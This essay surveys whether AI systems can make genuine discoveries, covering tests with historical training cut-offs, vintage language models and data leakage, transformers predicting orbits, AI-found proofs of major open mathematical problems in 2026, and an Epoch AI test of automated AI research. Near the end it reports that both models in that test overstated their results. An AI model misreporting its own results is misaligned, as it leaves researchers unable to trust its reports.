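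They also accept that a self-improving system eventually needs outside information. They recommend letting the model choose what to look for, because more data of a kind it can already predict would teach it little.

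## Tests of discovery: models with historical cut-offs and new mathematics

Most experiments on self-improvement use problems with known answers. To test whether a model can discover something new, researchers can hide a past discovery from it or give it an unsolved problem. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, favours hiding general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

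At the Indian Institute of Science on 17 February 2026, Hassabis suggested training an AI system on what people knew by about 1911 and testing whether it could come up with general relativity. According to the transcript in IISc's *FIRESIDE CHAT* (2026), he regards this as a test of artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human. He said that today's systems would fail it and that success was a few years away. *The Einstein Test* (2025) had already proposed treating the reproduction of celebrated human achievements as a sign of superintelligence.

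A model that discovered general relativity from the evidence available in 1911 would not violate the data processing inequality. Einstein worked from much the same evidence, and he finished the theory before its most famous confirmation, the observation that the Sun bends starlight. If the evidence of 1911 favours general relativity over its rivals, a good enough learner can find the theory from it. If it doesn't, Einstein's success depended partly on his preferences among theories, and a model would need similar preferences.

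### Zahavy's argument that language models cannot jump

Hassabis's colleague Tom Zahavy argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that current language models would fail for a structural reason. He relies on the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference. If we know that every bean in a bag is white, we can deduce that the next one we draw will be white. If we draw many beans and they are all white, we can conclude by induction that the whole bag is white. If we find a white bean on the table, we can guess by abduction that it came from the bag. Zahavy also counts inventing a new rule to explain something surprising as abduction.

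He thinks that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but that new axioms of physics require abduction. He calls this step the "jump", after a diagram in which Einstein drew a leap from experience to axioms.

Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced general relativity's new account of space and time, because Newton's theory left almost no prediction error for a learning system to reduce. The theory assumes that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity acts on, and experiments had confirmed this to about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, whose closest point to the Sun moved about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more per century than expected. Astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan.

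If Mercury's motion were the only thing to explain, the arithmetic would support him. A program for Newton's theory could add 43 arcseconds per century to it. The number takes fewer than seven bits and the instruction to add it doesn't take many more, while a program for curved spacetime is much longer.

Other revolutions in physics did start from large errors. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) extends Zahavy's argument to Max Planck, whose work on heat radiation led to quantum theory. It argues that a theory can accommodate small discrepancies, but an unbounded contradiction requires new axioms. Classical physics implied that a hot object should radiate infinite energy, so a system trained to reduce errors would have had a large one to reduce.

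### Was unification a kind of compression?

One reply to Zahavy is that Einstein was compressing the laws of physics rather than a table of observations. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, but Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. A single theory covering both might be shorter than two theories and a rule for when to use each. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, similarly judge progress in physics by whether a discovery compresses more phenomena into a simpler and more powerful mathematical structure.

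Zahavy answers that the simplicity was visible only afterwards. Einstein abandoned equations and worked through years of growing complexity, so a system that rewarded compression might have kept patching Newton's theory instead.

This is a good objection to learners that improve in small steps, as neural networks do. It doesn't apply to an ideal learner with unlimited computing power, which can compare finished programs without having to turn one into another step by step. For such a learner, what matters is which complete theory is shortest, and that is less obvious than either side suggests. In 1913 the physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory that reconciled gravity with special relativity using one quantity at each point in space and time, while Einstein's uses ten. Nordström's theory predicted no bending of light and got Mercury's orbit wrong, but with a small correction for Mercury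 it could have matched the observations of the day.

The choice of programming language may affect which of the two theories has the shorter program, and the data can't settle that choice. Compression therefore gives a reason to replace Newton's theory, contrary to Zahavy's claim, but may not have been enough to select Einstein's.

### What a cut-off in 1911 would test

Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly derive general relativity from the assumptions Einstein had in 1915. Much of Einstein's later work was a search for equations that satisfied his principles. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations. They rejected them because they wrongly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity, and the mistake took two years to find.

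Hassabis's 1911 cut-off is too late to test the jump that Zahavy considers impossible. Einstein had his crucial idea, that acceleration mimics gravity, in 1907 and published it in a review of relativity. A complete library from 1911 would contain that idea, so a model trained on it could pass the test without making the jump.

Zahavy traces Einstein's 1907 idea to physical experience. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space, where released objects would seem to fall exactly as they do on Earth. Zahavy thinks language models can't simulate such situations because they handle only words, and he proposes giving AI systems interactive simulated worlds in which to experiment.

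This is the weakest part of his case. The thought experiment can be stated in one sentence, and models' training text contains many descriptions of falling. Zahavy also says the ARC puzzles require an abductive leap and lack only the physical element, and language models have scored close to the maximum on the first two versions. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes the limit as still debated, because systems such as Google's Co-Scientist have generated hypotheses whose predictions laboratories later confirmed. This evidence makes a lack of bodily experience a doubtful explanation for any failure to invent an axiom of physics, though it doesn't show that a model could invent one.

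Asking an ordinary model to reinvent relativity would prove nothing, because its training data contains many accounts of relativity. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much such knowledge helps. For three historical episodes and two invented ones, a 20-billion-parameter model had to pick which of two explanations reinterpreted the evidence. It was right in 87% of 60 trials with the original names and 48% with substitutes; guessing would give 50%. On relativity it scored 100% either way, because the formula is recognisable from its algebra.

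### Language models from the past

Several groups have therefore trained "vintage" models only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, April 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. It also describes a modern twin with the same design, trained on web text with the same amount of computation.

One test of the vintage models used Python, a programming language from the 1990s and so newer than their training text. Each prompt contained a few example Python programs and a new task, and each model had 100 attempts. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones but improved slowly with size. Their correct answers were all either single simple lines, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example.

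In the best example, the prompt contained a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues suggest that this shows some understanding of inverse functions. The change is modest, but copying alone would have kept the plus sign. The prompt supplied the information about Python, so the result is also consistent with the data processing inequality.

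The programmer Michael Hla tried something closer to Hassabis's test. For his project, Machina Mirabilis, he trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model, GPT-1900, on text from before 1900 and gave it the observations that led physicists to relativity and quantum theory. Shalyt and colleagues mention the project as an attempt at the test but conclude that no AI system has made a discovery based on a new physical principle or mathematical framework.

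Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared these models with their own, TypewriterLM, in *A Language Model from 1913*. The table shows each model's percentage of correct answers on two sets of school science questions, where guessing gives about 25%, and the percentage of historical events it could describe. For events before the cut-off, the model also had to give the right year. For later events, any correct information beyond what the question contained counted, since it would suggest that modern text had leaked into the training data.

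| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier science | Harder science | Earlier events | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7 | 23.9 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3 | 27.9 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8 | 35.6 | 34.5 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4 | 51.6 | not tested | not tested |

The science scores come from the models after basic training, and the history scores from versions trained further to answer questions.

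GPT-1900 does no better than guessing on the harder school questions, so its failure to discover relativity is very weak evidence about transformers in general. Unfamiliar modern language explains some of the gap between it and the modern model. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of common sense in the style of the 1800s, GPT-1900's score rose from 32.3% to 36.0%, while the modern model's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Poor scans also hurt performance. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on old texts transcribed by conventional software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, although simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

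The training data are also a poor source of physics. Papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's text. Its corpus is entirely in English and talkie's is mostly in English, but Einstein published his early work on relativity in German.

### How the future leaks into old text

Removing all information from after the cut-off date is difficult. An earlier version of talkie had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, and the released version has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Old books can contain modern introductions and footnotes, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals that the catalogue dated by their first issue.

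The low leakage rates in the table may understate how much leaked, because a model that can't recall most of the history in its training text may also fail to recall what leaked. One leak could be enough to spoil a test of whether a model can discover relativity, and it could be as small as a 500-token encyclopedia article, which would make up about one part in a hundred million of TypewriterLM's text.

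Training a model to hold a conversation can also add modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used one version of Claude to judge talkie's answers and another to generate practice conversations with talkie. Modern language models wrote the answers that GPT-1900 was trained on to follow instructions. TypewriterLM avoids some of this because its training answers could use only words from an old source passage and a short list of common words.

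A small model's failure is therefore weak evidence, but a success would be strong evidence if researchers could rule out leakage. Larger models' failures will be more informative, but these models will also memorise more of any leaked text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

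### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Artificial data avoid the problem of leaks, because researchers know exactly what the model has seen. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts the motion of planets also learns Newton's law of gravity. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

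They then trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet. If it had been using Newton's law all along, a few examples should have been enough. Instead its forces were badly wrong. The researchers used software to find the formula that best matched the predicted forces, and got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

where m₁ is one of the two masses. The distance between the bodies, which matters most in Newton's law, does not appear at all. The same software recovered the correct law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

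That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, which has very little effect on its path around a much heavier sun. This limits how accurately any learner could predict the force from the path alone, but it doesn't obviously explain why the formulas changed from one sample to another.

The task also did not require Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on each other, so each planet follows an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler had discovered before Newton was born. A model could predict every orbit by fitting an ellipse to the earlier positions and continuing along it, and the training loss does not reward it for also learning about forces.

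Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that changes to the model's design determined which kind of law it learned. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues instead gave their transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

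They also varied how many past positions it could see. Newton's law needs only two, because the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²

where Δt is the time step and a(t) is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends the path towards the sun. With two positions, the researchers could read the force from the transformer's internal activity almost exactly (R² about 0.999). With 100 positions, the force was less clear (about 0.9), but they could read the shape of the ellipse almost exactly (about 0.998).

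The transformer that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions, because using many positions averages out the noise. Choosing a model by its accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the Keplerian model over the Newtonian one. Liu and colleagues describe their design choices as minimal, but they chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, knowledge that a physicist looking for an unknown law would lack.

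### The mathematics of 2026

Unsolved problems are a cleaner test than old discoveries, because an answer that nobody has found can't leak into the training data. AI systems solved many such problems in mathematics in the second half of 2026.

Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns sets of polynomials that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The conjecture was that if a certain determinant built from their derivatives is a constant other than zero, other polynomials can always reverse the transformation. A counterexample must meet the determinant condition while sending two different inputs to the same output. Mathematicians can check a counterexample with routine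 algebra, although finding one took decades.

In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can "blow up", meaning that the predicted speed becomes infinite at some point. The company certified the proof in Lean, according to Scientific American.

On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, again with a version for Lean. Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the result makes it NP-hard to improve even slightly on the standard approximations for many optimisation problems, so no fast method can do this unless P equals NP. One such problem is dividing people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite sides. A known method always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number, and guaranteeing more is NP-hard. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz,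 who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November and was also checked in Lean. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

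In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI systems do not seem to succeed mainly by searching for counterexamples.

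### Why new theorems do not break the inequality

As with any deduction, the axioms already determine these theorems, so the data processing inequality does not rule them out. Kolmogorov complexity makes the same point about the proofs themselves. Let T be a provable statement and p its shortest proof, taking the first in alphabetical order if there are several. Then

K(p) ≤ K(axioms) + K(T) + c

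A short program can generate every possible string in order of length, check whether each is a valid proof of a given theorem, and stop at the first valid proof. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis found this way would contain hardly any information beyond the axioms and the hypothesis, however long it was.

That program would take too long to finish, because the number of strings to check grows exponentially with their length. The difficulty is in finding the proof, which the conservation argument does not limit.

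Nobody knew these proofs, so the results refute the popular claim that models can only repeat what people already know. A critic can still say that the models recombined familiar parts, but human mathematicians do the same.

These theorems are weaker evidence about Zahavy's argument, because he expected AI to master deduction. Shalyt and colleagues point out that Lean can show that a conclusion follows from fixed axioms but not that the axioms need replacing. Still, Zahavy thinks every field needs the jump, with abstract structures replacing physical experience in mathematics. If Moshkovitz is right that the Unique Games proof contains a completely new construction, it's hard to see why that would not count as a jump.

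### People, search and proof checkers

All of these results came from systems that had learned from rewards as well as from predicting a fixed body of text. The systems could also try many approaches and, in several cases, test their work in Lean.

Checking matters because a model that goes beyond its data will also produce falsehoods. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) analyses this with the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method for judging how much a sample has missed. If 200 of 1,000 sampled facts appear exactly once, the chance that the next fact will be new is about 20%. Discoveries must come from what the sample missed, but so do plausible false statements. The paper shows that even a narrow frontier of promising conjectures does not fully separate the two. A proof checker can separate them for statements that have formal proofs.

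The human contribution is harder to measure. Marcus gives much of the credit for the Riemann proof to expert guidance and Lean, but an earlier result suggests a more even division of work. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude, while working on the Riemann hypothesis, had instead proved something new about the zeros. Claude offered to write a paper and recommended that a number theorist check it. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined the argument and its relation to earlier work, while Claude and another employee, Eric Easley, produced a version that passed a standard Lean validation tool.

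Choosing the problem and the method can matter as much as writing the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took on Navier–Stokes after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denies this. If he is right, the proof would still be new, but part of the credit would belong to the people who found a promising approach.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede raise a different objection, about understanding. Lean can certify that every step of a proof is valid even if no mathematician can explain why the theorem is true. Alpöge announced in August that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, meaning that complex numbers can serve as its coordinates in a consistent way. His nearly 100-page paper, which he wrote using Claude, answered a famous question, but the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid described it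 to Quanta Magazine as "so poorly written".

But understanding can come later. Shalyt and colleagues report that the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was opaque at first, and that researchers then worked out how it functioned and generalised it in geometric terms that people can follow. The objection also concerns how much a result is worth to mathematicians rather than whether it is new, since a proof that nobody understands can't be a copy of one that somebody already had.

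### Inventing a better way to train a model

Success in mathematics does not automatically carry over to other research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that matched a recent human-designed one they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their reports overstated their results.

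Claude Fable 5 had also found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture less than three months earlier. One likely reason for the difference is that a counterexample can be checked with algebra, whereas a new training method has to be tested in experiments that cost money and can give misleading results by chance. The overstated reports suggest that the models also judged their own evidence badly, which a proof checker would have prevented in mathematics.

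This was a single task, and two newer models have since outperformed both, without fully solving it. The newer models already knew about the human method, so their scores can't show how much of the improvement came from invention.
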